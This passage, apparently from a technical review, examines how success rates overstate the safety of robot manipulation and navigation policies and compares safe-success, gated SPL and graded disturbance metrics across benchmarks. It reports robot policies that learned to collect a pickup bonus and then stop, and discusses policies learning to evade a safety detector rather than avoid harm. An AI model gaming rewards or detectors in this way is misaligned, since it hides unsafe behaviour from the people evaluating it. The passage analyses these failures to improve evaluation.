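The risk of collision also differed greatly between benchmarks. Bae and colleagues put an obstacle on every route, and Xu and colleagues filled the pavements with pedestrians, while the robots in R2R-CE moved through empty buildings. An average of the collision rates would mostly reflect how many benchmarks of each kind it included. Comparisons between agents within one benchmark are more reliable, if the agents also have the same sensors and the same collision setting.

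## How much does success rate overstate robot manipulation?

The overstatement depends mostly on how many loose objects are near the robot. In simulated rooms that contained little besides the objects needed for the task, about 6% of successful runs disturbed another object or pressed hard on the furniture. With 6 to 15 extra objects in the way, 21–30% did. In a benchmark whose tasks all centered on a hazard, 71% of successful runs were unsafe.

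### What a check of the final state misses

Suppose a robot has to take an apple from a shelf and put it on a plate. The benchmark counts the run as a success if the apple is on the plate and the gripper is open at the end. As the robot takes the apple out, its forearm strikes the shelf. The apple in its gripper then knocks over a bottle, and as the arm comes down, the wrist drags a tissue box 6 cm across the table. The robot still releases the apple onto the plate, so the benchmark counts the run as a full success.

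Checking more of the final state would catch some of this, but not all:

| Event | Position of the apple at the end | Start and end positions of the other objects | Contact force during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm strikes the shelf | Misses it | Misses it, because the shelf stays put | Detects it if the blow is hard enough |
| Apple knocks over the bottle | Misses it | Detects it | May miss it, because a light bottle offers little resistance |
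| Wrist drags the tissue box | Misses it | Detects it | May miss it, because the box slides easily |

A benchmark therefore needs at least two detectors to record all three accidents, and it must still allow the gripper to touch the apple.

### The first measurements, in 2021

*ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) added an arm to the robots in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms with movable objects. The robot had to drive to an object in a kitchen, pick it up and carry it to given coordinates within 200 steps. The simulator simplified grasping by letting the robot pick up any object that touched a small sphere at the end of its arm.

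ManipulaTHOR reported the usual success rate and a "success rate without disturbance", which counts a success only if the robot's arm and body did not hit or move other objects.

| Test | Success rate | Success rate without disturbance | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kitchens, familiar objects | 68.7% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| New kitchens, new objects | 62.1% | 32.7% | 47.3% |
| Familiar kitchens, new objects | 74.6% | 32.2% | 56.8% |

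With new objects, the robot succeeded 12.5 points more often in kitchens it had trained in than in new ones, but its success rate without disturbance was about the same in both. Its highest success rate was in the test where it disturbed things most often.

Ehsani and colleagues also trained a robot with no camera. It received the distances from its arm to the object and from the object to the goal, but no information about what lay in between. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with familiar objects in new kitchens, compared with 68.7% for the robot with a depth camera. Yet the unsafe share was almost the same, at 45% without the camera and 43% with it. The robot without a camera probably succeeded mainly where there was little to hit, which would make its unsafe share misleadingly low. Even so, the robot with the camera had not learned to use it to avoid collisions. Its training reward included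 a bonus for picking up the object but, as in the early Habitat tests, no penalty for collisions.

The stricter score is also flawed, because in some episodes the robot had to move another object, such as a bowl in front of a tomato, to reach its target. Such a run cannot count as undisturbed however careful the robot is, so some of the gap between the two scores comes from the tasks.

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* by comparing only the start and end of each episode. They added up how far every object except the target had ended from its original position, and counted a successful run as undisturbed if the total was less than about 1 cm. The robot could therefore move the bowl and put it back, or bump into a wall, without the run counting as disturbed.

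### Training a robot to leave things alone

Ni and colleagues first improved the robot's network and trained it for longer, without any penalty for disturbance. They then added a penalty to the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the original reward at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the total distance of the other objects from their original positions. The weight $\lambda$ is 15. Pushing a chair 10 cm out of place deducts 1.5 points, and pushing it back restores them. The original reward gave 10 points for success, so moving objects by a total of 67 cm cancels that bonus. If we ignore that training gives less weight to later rewards, the deductions add up to 15 times the total displacement at the end of the episode.

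They tested the robots with new objects in new kitchens:

| Training | Success rate | Success rate without disturbance | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 20 million steps, no penalty | 61.7% | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Improved network, 45 million steps, no penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 57.1% |
| Improved network, 45 million steps, penalty throughout | 18.0% | 10.5% | 41.7% |
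| Improved network, 20 million steps without the penalty, then 25 million with it | 80.1% | 46.5% | 41.9% |

In the first two rows, the success rate rose by 21 points, but the rate of success without disturbance rose by less than 6.

Ni and colleagues ran 20 trainings that applied the penalty from the start, counting variants with extra learning tasks, and 16 of them produced robots that succeeded less than 10% of the time. These robots picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes and ended the episode about seven steps later. They had learned to collect the bonus for picking it up and stop before they could disturb anything. A violation rate reported without a success rate would make such a robot look safe.

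Introducing the penalty after the robots had learned the task worked much better. The success rate without disturbance rose by 11 points compared with training for the same time without a penalty, and the overall success rate fell by less than 3 points. The robots also learned to move objects and put them back, and did so in about 5% of episodes.

Even after this training, more than two-fifths of the successes left something out of place. Most of these disturbances were limited, since the success rate was already around 80% when Ni and colleagues allowed up to 1 m of total displacement. Graded scores are worth considering because a 1 cm threshold treats a nudged mug the same as a coffee maker on the floor.

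### What happens in a cluttered room

Five years later, Kim and colleagues still listed the shortage of safety benchmarks for manipulation as one of the field's gaps. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) is one such benchmark, with 80 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. Sixty tasks require a single skill, such as picking an apple out of the sink. The other twenty require two to four in sequence, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out, closing the cabinet and putting the item on a shelf.

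Each task has a clean and a cluttered version. The clean version contains only the furniture and the objects needed for the task. The cluttered version adds 6 to 15 obstacles, such as bottles, plant pots and staplers. A program places them in the space the arm sweeps through in a standard demonstration, so a robot that repeats that movement will hit them.

Li, Eret and colleagues use the name "hard success rate" for their safe success rate, which counts a collision if either of two things happens during the episode:

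- an object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians, which is about 6 degrees;
- the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar.

In the apple example, the bottle and the tissue box would each make the run count as unsafe. Hitting the shelf would count only if the arm kept pressing on it, so a short, sharp knock could pass as safe.

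The three policies tested (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) are vision-language-action models, which are trained networks that control a robot by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Each policy learned from the same 16,000 demonstrations and then attempted 1,600 clean and 1,600 cluttered episodes.

| Policy | Success rate, clean | Hard success rate, clean | Success rate, cluttered | Hard success rate, cluttered | Unsafe share of successes, clean → cluttered |
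|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 66% | 61% | 48% | 6% → 21% |
| π0 | 60% | 56% | 47% | 33% | 7% → 30% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 47% | 40% | 28% | 6% → 30% |

Success rate overstated safe success by only 3 or 4 points in clean rooms, but by 12 to 14 points in cluttered rooms.

Almost all of the extra collisions were with loose objects:

| Policy | Episodes that disturbed an object, clean → cluttered | Episodes with hard furniture contact, clean → cluttered |
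|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3% → 27% | 9% → 8% |
| π0 | 3% → 37% | 12% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 3% → 35% | 7% → 6% |

The clean rooms had very few objects that a robot could disturb by mistake, so the 3% figure is a poor measure of how careful the robots were. The furniture was present in both versions, and the robots' contact with it hardly changed. This suggests that the robots were about equally clumsy in both versions, and hit more objects in the cluttered rooms because there were more to hit.

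Six obstacles were enough to cause most of the decline in performance. With six, the hard success rate was 16 points lower than in clean rooms for π0.5 and 21 points lower for X-VLA, and collision rates roughly tripled. Adding more, up to fifteen, made little further difference. A benchmark with six objects in the arm's path would therefore reveal most of the problem, which might not show up with two or three distant objects added as decoration.

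The room affected the share of unsafe successes more than the number of obstacles did. In the kitchen with a fridge and deep cabinets, 40–49% of successes in clutter were unsafe, depending on the policy, compared with 11–19% in the office. In that kitchen, π0.5 and X-VLA both had a 65% success rate, but their hard success rates were 39% and 33%.

A motion planner produced all the demonstrations and routed the arms around obstacles, so the demonstrations can't have taught the robots to hit things. Li, Eret and colleagues also trained π0.5 on subsets of the demonstrations and tested it on 12 tasks. After training only in clean rooms, it succeeded in 24% of cluttered episodes, and it succeeded without a collision in 16% of episodes. After training only in cluttered rooms, these figures rose to 55% and 38%. Training in clutter more than doubled both rates, but the share of successes that involved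 a collision fell only from 34% to 31%.

### How much of the drop comes from contact?

Li, Eret and colleagues say that failed grasps and visual confusion, as well as collisions, probably contributed to the decline in performance in cluttered scenes. In one example, the robot put an apple down on top of an obstacle instead of on the table. In another, the gripper pushed the target away before it could grasp it.

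Their figures allow a rough division. The hard success rate can fall because the robot succeeds less often, or because more of its successes involve a collision:

| Policy | Fall in hard success rate, clean to cluttered | From fewer successes | From more successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| π0 | 23 points | 13 points | 10 points |
| X-VLA | 19 points | 10 points | 9 points |

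Success rate therefore captures only about half of the fall, the part that comes from ordinary failures.

Collisions may also have caused some of the failures, but by the same arithmetic, 42–55% of the failed runs in clutter, depending on the policy, involved no counted collision. The other failed runs might have failed even without a collision.

The stricter score also left the order of the policies unchanged. In clutter, π0.5 led X-VLA by 21 points on success rate and 20 points on hard success rate. Success rate was therefore enough to identify the best policy, but it overstated by 13 points how often π0.5 would do the job without disturbing anything.

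Li, Eret and colleagues compare π0.5 with X-VLA and conclude that task skill and collision avoidance are not in tension. But the third policy, π0, succeeded more often than X-VLA in clutter (47% against 40%) and also had collisions in more of its episodes (45% against 39%). Three policies are too few to establish a rule either way.

For π0.5, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 19% on single-skill tasks to 32% on longer tasks that chain several skills. The share of episodes that succeeded despite a collision was 9% in both groups, so the increase came entirely from failed runs. Li, Eret and colleagues infer that once a run goes wrong, the robot drifts into situations unlike its training and stops avoiding obstacles, and that chaining itself isn't the cause.

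That explanation fits the failed runs, but the successful runs were also unsafe more often on the chained tasks. Success was 21 points lower on those tasks, so the same 9% was a larger share of the successes. From the overall averages, we can estimate that the unsafe share of successes rose from about 13% to 18%.

### When every task contains a hazard

*SafeStage* measures what happens when the obvious way to do a task is unsafe. In one of its 97 simulated tasks, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. Picking up the can will make the bottle fall, so the safe solution is to move the bottle first.

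The benchmark groups its tasks by when the hazard should change the robot's behaviour. In 27 tasks, such as the one with the coffee can, the robot must deal with something before it moves the target. In 40 tasks, the danger comes during the movement, for example when the robot has to move a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. In the remaining 30, the danger is in how the robot leaves things. For example, it might drop an orange onto a plate from too high, and the orange would count as a success when it landed but then roll off. To detect this, the simulation runs for five more seconds after the task is complete, with the arm held still.

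Four policies each made 2,910 attempts with the ordinary instructions. The averages were:

| When the hazard arises | Violation rate | Success rate | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target moves | 91.8% | 30.5% | 3.8% | 26.7% | 87% |
| During the movement | 67.9% | 34.8% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 51% |
| After the task is complete | 52.1% | 35.2% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 84% |
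| All tasks | 69.7% | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 71% |

Safe and unsafe successes are shares of all runs, so they add up to the success rate, apart from rounding. The three violation rates come from different sets of tasks, because the benchmark checks only one kind of hazard in each task.

The violation rate was lowest for hazards left after the task, but a robot usually has to deliver an object before it can leave it in a dangerous position, and most runs never got that far. When a robot completed one of these tasks, it left a hazard 84% of the time. Among the policies, GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate on these tasks (39.3%) and the lowest success rate overall (10.6%). *SafeStage* suggests that it may have looked safer partly because it rarely reached the final placement.

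The developers chose situations in which the direct approach causes harm, so the 71% figure is not an estimate for everyday tasks. Still, each task had at least one safe solution, and the developers discarded any task in which every success would count as unsafe. They also asked people to judge videos of 240 runs without seeing the automatic verdict. The people agreed with 95.8% of the violations the program had flagged, and the program had caught 98.8% of the violations the people saw.

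One of the four policies was π0.5, which *RoboPRO* also tested. In *SafeStage*, 72% of its successes were unsafe, compared with 21% in the cluttered rooms of *RoboPRO*. The tasks and the training each explain part of this difference. *RoboPRO* trained π0.5 on the tasks with demonstrations that avoided obstacles, but *SafeStage* gave it no such training.

Adding a general request to work safely barely changed the safe success rate, which went from 9.8% to 10.1%. When the instruction described the hazard, for instance by telling the robot not to move the can until the bottle was safely elsewhere, the safe success rate fell to 5.9% and the overall success rate to 22.0%. The more detailed wording reduced violations after the task from 52.1% to 45.7%, but increased those during the movement from 67.9% to 77.9%. The longer instruction seems to have been harder for these policies to follow, and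 few of them changed the order of their actions in response to the warning.

### Do success and safety fall together?

Success rate would at least warn of danger if damaging a policy always reduced its success and safety together. *Don't Run with Scissors* provides a test of this because it studies pruning, which deletes some of the connections in a working policy's network so that it can run on a robot's small onboard computer. The study deleted half of the connections in nearly every layer, which language models usually tolerate well.

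An episode counted as unsafe if the arm collided with something, a joint came very close to its mechanical limit, an object moved faster than 1 m/s, or the robot left its permitted area. For OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model, the effect on safety depended on the group of simulated tasks:

| Task group | Success rate, before → after pruning | Rise in the share of unsafe episodes |
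|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 85.2% → 0.0% | 18.2 points |
| Varied objects | 85.8% → 13.4% | 23.0 points |
| Varied goals | 77.0% → 0.8% | 1.4 points |
| Long tasks | 55.8% → 0.0% | 11.6 points |

Success and safety both got worse in all four groups, but not in proportion. On the tasks with varied goals, the success rate fell almost to zero while the share of unsafe episodes hardly rose. A robot that has stopped doing anything useful may also have stopped reaching for things, which would limit the harm it can do.

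The two measures also diverged after the researchers repaired the networks by adding back a compact approximation of the deleted connections. Averaged over OpenVLA and a second model, success fell from about 76% before pruning to 40% after the repair, while the share of unsafe episodes rose by only 1.5 points.

The unpruned model is more worrying because nothing in its success rate indicated a safety problem. On the tasks with varied layouts, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.2% of episodes, but 33.4% of all episodes were unsafe. Even if every failure (14.8% of episodes) was unsafe, at least 18.6% of all episodes must have been both successful and unsafe. That is more than a fifth of the successes, and the share could be as high as 39%. The tasks weren't designed around hazards, so these results are closer to ordinary use than the *SafeStage* figures, although some violations may have been strained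 joints rather than contact with anything.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation alone, including all results from *ManipulaTHOR*, Ni and colleagues, *RoboPRO* and *SafeStage*. *SafeStage* acknowledges that its simulator doesn't fully capture damage to materials, sensor noise or the sense of touch. The pruning researchers ran one manipulation test on a real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to pick up an apple and put it in a bin. In ten trials each, the unpruned policy succeeded nine times, the pruned policy never succeeded, and the repaired policy succeeded six times. The pruned policy was unsafe in nine trials, in which the robot hit the table, hit its own body or reached beyond the table's edges. The researchers report that the repaired policy was fully safe again. Ten trials are enough to show that pruning broke the policy, but too few to tell whether the repaired version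 is really less successful than the original.

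## What changes when only safe successes count?

Counting only safe successes can rank a careful robot above one that takes a more direct path but hits things. But the safe success rate scores every failed run as zero, whether the robot stood still or knocked over a vase. Each of the other common rates also omits some information.

### Four outcomes in 100 episodes

Suppose a robot attempts 100 episodes with these results:

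| | No violation | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Failure | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The table gives four rates:

- The success rate is 60/100, or 60%.
- The violation rate is 35/100, or 35%.
- The safe success rate is 45/100, or 45%.
- The unsafe share of successes is 15/60, or 25%.

The four cells must add up to 100, so we need three independent numbers to fill them in. No two of the rates are enough:

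| Rates reported | What we can work out | What we can't |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of success rate, safe success rate and unsafe share | 45 safe and 15 unsafe successes | How many of the 40 failures were unsafe |
| Safe success rate and violation rate | 45 safe successes and 20 safe failures | How many of the 35 violations happened in successful runs |
| Success rate and violation rate | The row and column totals | Any single cell; safe successes could number 25 to 60 |
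| Violation rate and unsafe share | That safe successes outnumber unsafe ones by three to one | The success rate, which could be as low as 4% or as high as 84% |

The success rate ($SR$), violation rate ($VR$) and safe success rate ($SSR$) together recover the whole table:

$$\text{unsafe successes} = SR - SSR$$
$$\text{unsafe failures} = VR - (SR - SSR)$$
$$\text{safe failures} = 1 - VR - SSR$$

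The unsafe share can replace the safe success rate but not the violation rate, because it contains no information about failures. *SafeStage* reports the three rates we need. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests web agents and robot planners among others, reports all four outcomes directly.

### How each rate misleads on its own

Three more invented robots show what can go wrong:

| Robot | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Safe failures | Unsafe failures | Violation rate | Unsafe share of successes |
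|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 35% | 25% |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| Timid | 4 | 0 | 90 | 6 | 6% | 0% |
| Reckless | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55% | 10% |

The idle robot has the best violation rate because it never moves. The timid robot has an unsafe share of zero, but it completes the task in only 4% of attempts.

The reckless robot's problem is harder to detect. It matches the original robot's safe success rate and has a lower unsafe share, so it would look like the better robot in a paper that reported both numbers. But it causes a violation in 55 episodes, compared with 35 for the original. All the extra violations are in failed runs, where neither number counts them.

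Bae and colleagues use the ratio of safe success rate to success rate as their main measure of whether a task was done safely, because a low safe success rate could mean either that the robot often fails or that it often collides. The ratio removes that ambiguity, but the timid robot would score 100%, so the ratio has to be reported alongside the success rate.

### Writing a safety rule that a program can check

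Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, report all four outcomes for robot arms doing household tasks. They also measure how often a robot avoids violations by leaving everything alone. Their benchmark has 200 simulated tasks in six families, each with its own safety rule:

| Task family | Number of tasks | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter: take an object out of dense tableware | 55 | Nothing topples or falls to the floor; in 26 of the tasks, the robot must also not spill a liquid |
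| Cabinet: put an object in a drawer | 35 | Neither the object nor the obstacle in the way topples or falls |
| Lid: cap a container, then move it | 30 | The container stays on the table until the lid is on, and never falls |
| Stack: take an object from a stack | 28 | Nothing in the stack topples or falls |
| Jar: close a jar, then move it | 26 | The jar stays on the table until it is closed, and never topples or falls |
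| Dusty: wipe a container, then pour food into it | 26 | The robot never touches the food, and the food never falls |

Peng and colleagues write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The rule for the jar is

$$(\text{on table}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed})\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,(\text{upright and not fallen})$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always". $\mathbf{W}$ means "until", in a weak sense that doesn't require the second event to happen. A robot that leaves the jar open on the table all day therefore obeys the rule. The strong form of "until" would require the robot to close the jar, so an unfinished task would count as a safety violation.

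Software converts each part of the rule into a small automaton, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. For the first part, the automaton starts in a waiting state. If the jar closes, no later event can break this part of the rule. If the jar leaves the table while open, the automaton enters a reject state and stays there. At every step, the program reads the objects' positions, contacts and liquid from the simulator and updates the automaton. The run continues after a violation, so the robot can still finish the task and produce an unsafe success.

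The simulator counts an object as upright in the Clutter and Cabinet tasks if it tilts by less than 45 degrees, but a container of liquid must stay within 15 degrees. A spill means losing more than 15% of the liquid. Violations depend on what happens to the objects, so most contact is allowed. In a Clutter task without liquid, the robot could push every cup several centimetres without a violation, whereas *RoboPRO* would count a violation if a single cup moved 1 cm.

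Peng and colleagues also define a rate for irreversible violations, such as spilling a liquid, but they didn't mark any of the released rules as irreversible, so they report no results for this rate. In the published scores, a spilled drink counts the same as a toppled box that the robot could stand up again.

### Robots that never touch anything

A run counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The overall violation rate is then a product:

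$$\text{violation rate} = \text{share of runs engaged} \times \text{violation rate in engaged runs}$$

Counting only safe successes separates how often a robot acts from how safely it acts. Peng and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models before and after training them on 40 demonstrations per task. Every demonstration completed the task and passed the same safety rules.

| Model | Runs engaged, before → after | Violation rate in engaged runs | Violation rate in all runs |
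|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.3% → 83.7% | 54.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
| π0 | 56.3% → 95.8% | 29.6% → 24.8% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 33.0% → 88.7% | 51.2% → 42.1% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

In the last column, π0 and SmolVLA look more dangerous after training because they touched things much more often. Once they touched something, both were less likely than before to cause a violation. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the robot is used. A household that leaves it running would see more accidents but would also get more done.

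The same calculation explains why the trained SmolVLA's violation rate fell from 37.3% to 31.3% when the instructions were reworded. The violation rate in engaged runs stayed at 42%, so the whole drop came from an increase in runs where the robot touched nothing relevant. Safe successes fell from 45 to 3 out of 600 runs.

Counting only engaged runs, in which the robot touches something, doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a robot can touch an object and achieve nothing. Before training, π0 touched something in 143 of its 165 Clutter runs, completed none and violated no rule. Excluding the Clutter tasks raises its violation rate in engaged runs from 30% to 51%.

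### What the trained policies scored

Peng and colleagues also trained a fourth model, GR00T N1.6. These are the results for 600 runs of each policy, three per task, along with π0.5 before training:

| Policy | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Safe failures | Unsafe failures | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 179 | 12 | 316 | 93 | 6% |
| π0 | 162 | 30 | 295 | 113 | 16% |
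| GR00T N1.6 | 93 | 25 | 339 | 143 | 21% |
| SmolVLA | 45 | 12 | 331 | 212 | 21% |
| π0.5 before training | 2 | 9 | 464 | 125 | 82% |

The trained π0.5 and π0 succeeded in almost the same number of runs, 191 and 192, but π0 had two and a half times as many unsafe successes. Most violations, however, happened in failed runs. For SmolVLA, 212 of the 224 runs with a violation were failures, so the unsafe share of successes reflects only a small part of the danger.

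These averages also depend heavily on Clutter, where no policy violated a rule in any run. Clutter accounted for 132 of the 179 safe successes for π0.5 and 44 of the 45 for SmolVLA. In the other five families, the share of successes that were unsafe was 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T and 92% for SmolVLA. The last figure comes from only 13 successes, but the pattern is clear enough to make a single average for the whole benchmark misleading.

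Safe success and safety during engaged runs can also move in opposite directions. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues trained and tested π0.5 with the formal safety rule added to its instructions. In the Jar tasks, the share of engaged runs without a violation rose from 61% to 69%, but the safe success rate fell from 27% to 14%. In the Stack tasks, the share without a violation fell from 70% to 63%, while the safe success rate rose from 20% to 27%. With about 80 runs in each test, some of this may be chance. Still, developers who tracked only one of these rates would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

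### Setting SPL to zero after a violation

Navigation benchmarks can apply the same condition to SPL. Let $V_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The gated score is

$$SPL_{\text{gated}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,(1-V_i)\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

A violation sets the episode's score to 0, however short the route was. In the earlier example, the robot could travel 10 m and touch an obstacle, or travel 11 m and keep clear. The order of the two routes reverses:

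| Route | SPL | Gated SPL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m with contact, always reaches the goal | 1 | 0 |
| 10 m with contact, fails in 5% of runs | 0.95 | 0 |
| 11 m without contact, always reaches the goal | 0.909 | 0.909 |

When only safe successes count, the short route scores higher than the longer one only if it touches the obstacle in fewer than 9.1% of runs. Under ordinary SPL, it could touch the obstacle in every run and still score higher, as long as contact caused failure in fewer than 9.1% of runs.

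Gated SPL cannot exceed the safe success rate because the path ratio is at most 1, so we can apply this limit to some of the navigation results without new tests. GPT-6 Astra had an SPL of 0.984 in the moving street but no safe successes, so its gated SPL was 0.

Some researchers already use this version of SPL, though without a separate name. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022) treats any trial with a collision as a failure and calculates SPL from the remaining successes. *When to Replan?* (2023) also defines success as reaching the goal without a collision and uses it in SPL. But its printed formula has the travelled length in the numerator, where the shortest length should be. Taken literally, the formula would give a perfect score to any safe run at least as long as the shortest route.

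Other papers apply the condition to success but not to SPL. In *VLAN* (2026), a run must avoid collisions to count as a success, but SPL includes every run that reaches the target region. A robot taking the 10 m contact route would therefore have a success rate of 0 and an SPL of 1. *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026) counts a real-robot run as a failure if a wheel even nudges an obstacle, but it reports ordinary SPL for its simulated tests.

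"Success rate" can mean different things in different benchmarks. *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) redefined the term to count only successes without collisions. Its scores would look low beside those of a benchmark that ignores collisions, even if the agents behaved identically.

### A contest that already uses a gate

The BARN Challenge, in which wheeled robots cross cramped obstacle courses, has used a similar score since 2022, with time in place of distance. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024), the organisers' report on the third contest, gives the current version:

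$$s_i = \mathbf{1}_i^{\text{success}} \times \frac{OT_i}{\text{clip}(AT_i,\ 2\,OT_i,\ 8\,OT_i)}$$

The first term is 1 only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. $AT_i$ is the time the robot took, and $OT_i$ is the shortest possible time at its top speed of 2 m/s. The clip function raises any time below $2\,OT_i$ to $2\,OT_i$ and lowers any time above $8\,OT_i$ to $8\,OT_i$, so a run that reaches the goal safely scores between 0.125 and 0.5.

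Recent results show how a gated score can hide the difference between a crash and a harmless failure. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) compares its navigation system with a rival called DRL-DCLP on 300 BARN maps:

| System | Success rate | Collision rate | Other failures | BARN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeDR-Nav | 86.33% | 3.00% | 10.67% | 0.4313 |
| DRL-DCLP | 84.00% | 6.67% | 9.33% | 0.4200 |

DRL-DCLP collided more than twice as often as the other system, but its score was only 0.011 lower. Both systems averaged about 0.5, the maximum, on successful runs, so the score was effectively half the success rate. A run that timed out lost the same 0.5 points as one that crashed.

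### Does a gate treat a graze like a crash?

Gated SPL would give the same score to a robot that brushed a curtain as to one that drove through a glass door. This is a serious weakness when the detector is very sensitive. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, a success counted as unsafe even if a graze shortened a step by only a fraction of a millimetre.

A benchmark can set a higher threshold for what counts as a violation, as *ManiGuard* does by counting toppled objects but not touched ones. It can also report severity separately, as *SafeVLA-Bench* does by putting the worst violation of each safety rule on a common scale, whether it was measured in newtons, millimetres or degrees. Policies ranked differently by severity than by how often they succeeded unsafely, so neither measure can replace the other.

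*NeuronsGym* (2023) uses a metric called "SaFety weighted by Path Length" instead of a gate. The metric checks for a collision at every time step, so a long slide along a wall counts for more than a brief touch. However, the duration of contact is only a rough guide to harm.

A gate also doesn't measure how close the robot came to a collision. Suppose a robot passes 1 cm from the obstacle and travels 10.1 m. A clean run scores 0.990, so cutting the corner still has a higher average score than the 11 m route if it causes a collision in fewer than 8.2% of runs. Yokoyama and colleagues criticised SPL for rewarding tight turns around obstacles. Gating weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

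Bae and colleagues measure this risk by dividing the robot's speed by its distance from the obstacle. At 0.5 m/s, the result is 1 per second when the robot is 50 cm away and 5 per second when it is 10 cm away. A benchmark could report this value beside gated SPL to show which safe runs were nearly unsafe.

### Long routes and arbitrary thresholds

Another objection is that long episodes offer more chances to fail. If a robot has a 1% chance of a collision in each metre, and the risks are independent, it completes 90% of 10 m routes without a collision but only 61% of 50 m routes. It would therefore score much lower on a benchmark with longer routes.

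For a user, the lower figure for longer trips is correct, because a longer trip is riskier. Episode length doesn't skew comparisons between agents that run the same episodes. To compare results across benchmarks, researchers can add a collision rate per metre or kilometre, though obstacles and detectors would still differ.

Thresholds are a harder problem because there is no natural limit on how far a mug may move or tilt. But ordinary success rates also depend on arbitrary thresholds, such as a success radius of 0.2 m in one task and 3 m in another. A practical solution is to report safe success at several thresholds, so readers can see whether the robots' ranking depends on the choice.

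Organisers may also have to revise their scoring choices. The first two BARN contests counted any time below $4\,OT_i$ as $4\,OT_i$, which capped the score at 0.25. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023), the report on the second contest, says that the organisers had picked the numbers by hand and that entries had since reached the cap. The organisers raised the cap to 0.5 for 2024 to encourage faster driving, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

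### Tuning a robot to the detector

Once a safety score affects rankings, developers have a reason to train on it, and a robot can learn to avoid the detector rather than harm. For example, if only forward steps can register a collision, a robot isn't penalized for turning into a shelf. *ManiGuard* has a less obvious gap. If something breaks the rule before the arm touches a relevant object, the run counts as safe whatever happens later. This never happened in the published tests, but a robot could in principle learn to exploit it during training.

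Using the detector in training is acceptable in itself. *SafeVLA-Bench* trained π0.5 with its own safety labels and raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%. The robot may have become safer, but it may also have learned unsafe behavior that the rules miss, which a score based on the same rules wouldn't show. A fairer test would rely on a detector that wasn't used in training, or on people who judge the runs without seeing the automatic verdict.

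Peng and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran three of their trained policies on a real arm. They compared 12 matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each, and a human operator judged the real runs. Safe success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (0.88), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). In the matched Clutter scenes, the program found no violations in 180 simulated runs, while the operator found them in 57 of 180 real runs. A clean record in simulation was therefore not enough to predict one on the real arm, though we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the program, because the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones and the operator may have judged more strictly.

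## Can a score weigh disturbance by its size?

Yes, several benchmarks lower the score according to how much the robot displaced or how hard it pushed, so nudging a chair reduces the score less than shoving a sofa. But a graded score also weighs disturbance against performance, and with the weights now in use, a slightly shorter route can raise the score more than leaving a heavy table in place.

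### When a robot has to push

Suppose a chair blocks the only doorway between a robot and its goal. A robot that avoids all contact fails the task. A robot that pushes the chair aside reaches the goal, but it also scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule against disturbance. If the benchmark exempts the chair from that rule, the robot gets the same score whether it pushes the chair 30 cm or across the room.

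Xia, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)*, argued that navigation research had understandably avoided contact because robots are expensive and contact is risky. In a cluttered home, though, a robot may need to open doors or push things aside, and existing measures would count that as a collision.

Sometimes contact is unavoidable. *Bench-NPIN* (Zhong, Caro and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated ship that has to cross a channel of broken ice. Once ice covers more than about 20% of the water, no collision-free route exists. A gate that zeroes any run with a collision would then give every ship zero, so a useful score has to measure how much ice each ship hits and how hard.

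### The Interactive Navigation Score

Xia and colleagues replaced the chairs, desks, doors, sofas and tables in 106 scanned buildings with models that a robot can move. They also scattered ten smaller objects, such as baskets, shoes and toys, on the floor. The robot has 1,000 time steps, or 100 seconds, to reach its goal.

Their Interactive Navigation Score (INS) has two parts, each between 0 and 1. Path efficiency is essentially SPL for one episode:

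$$P_{\text{eff}} = S\,\frac{L^*}{l_0}$$

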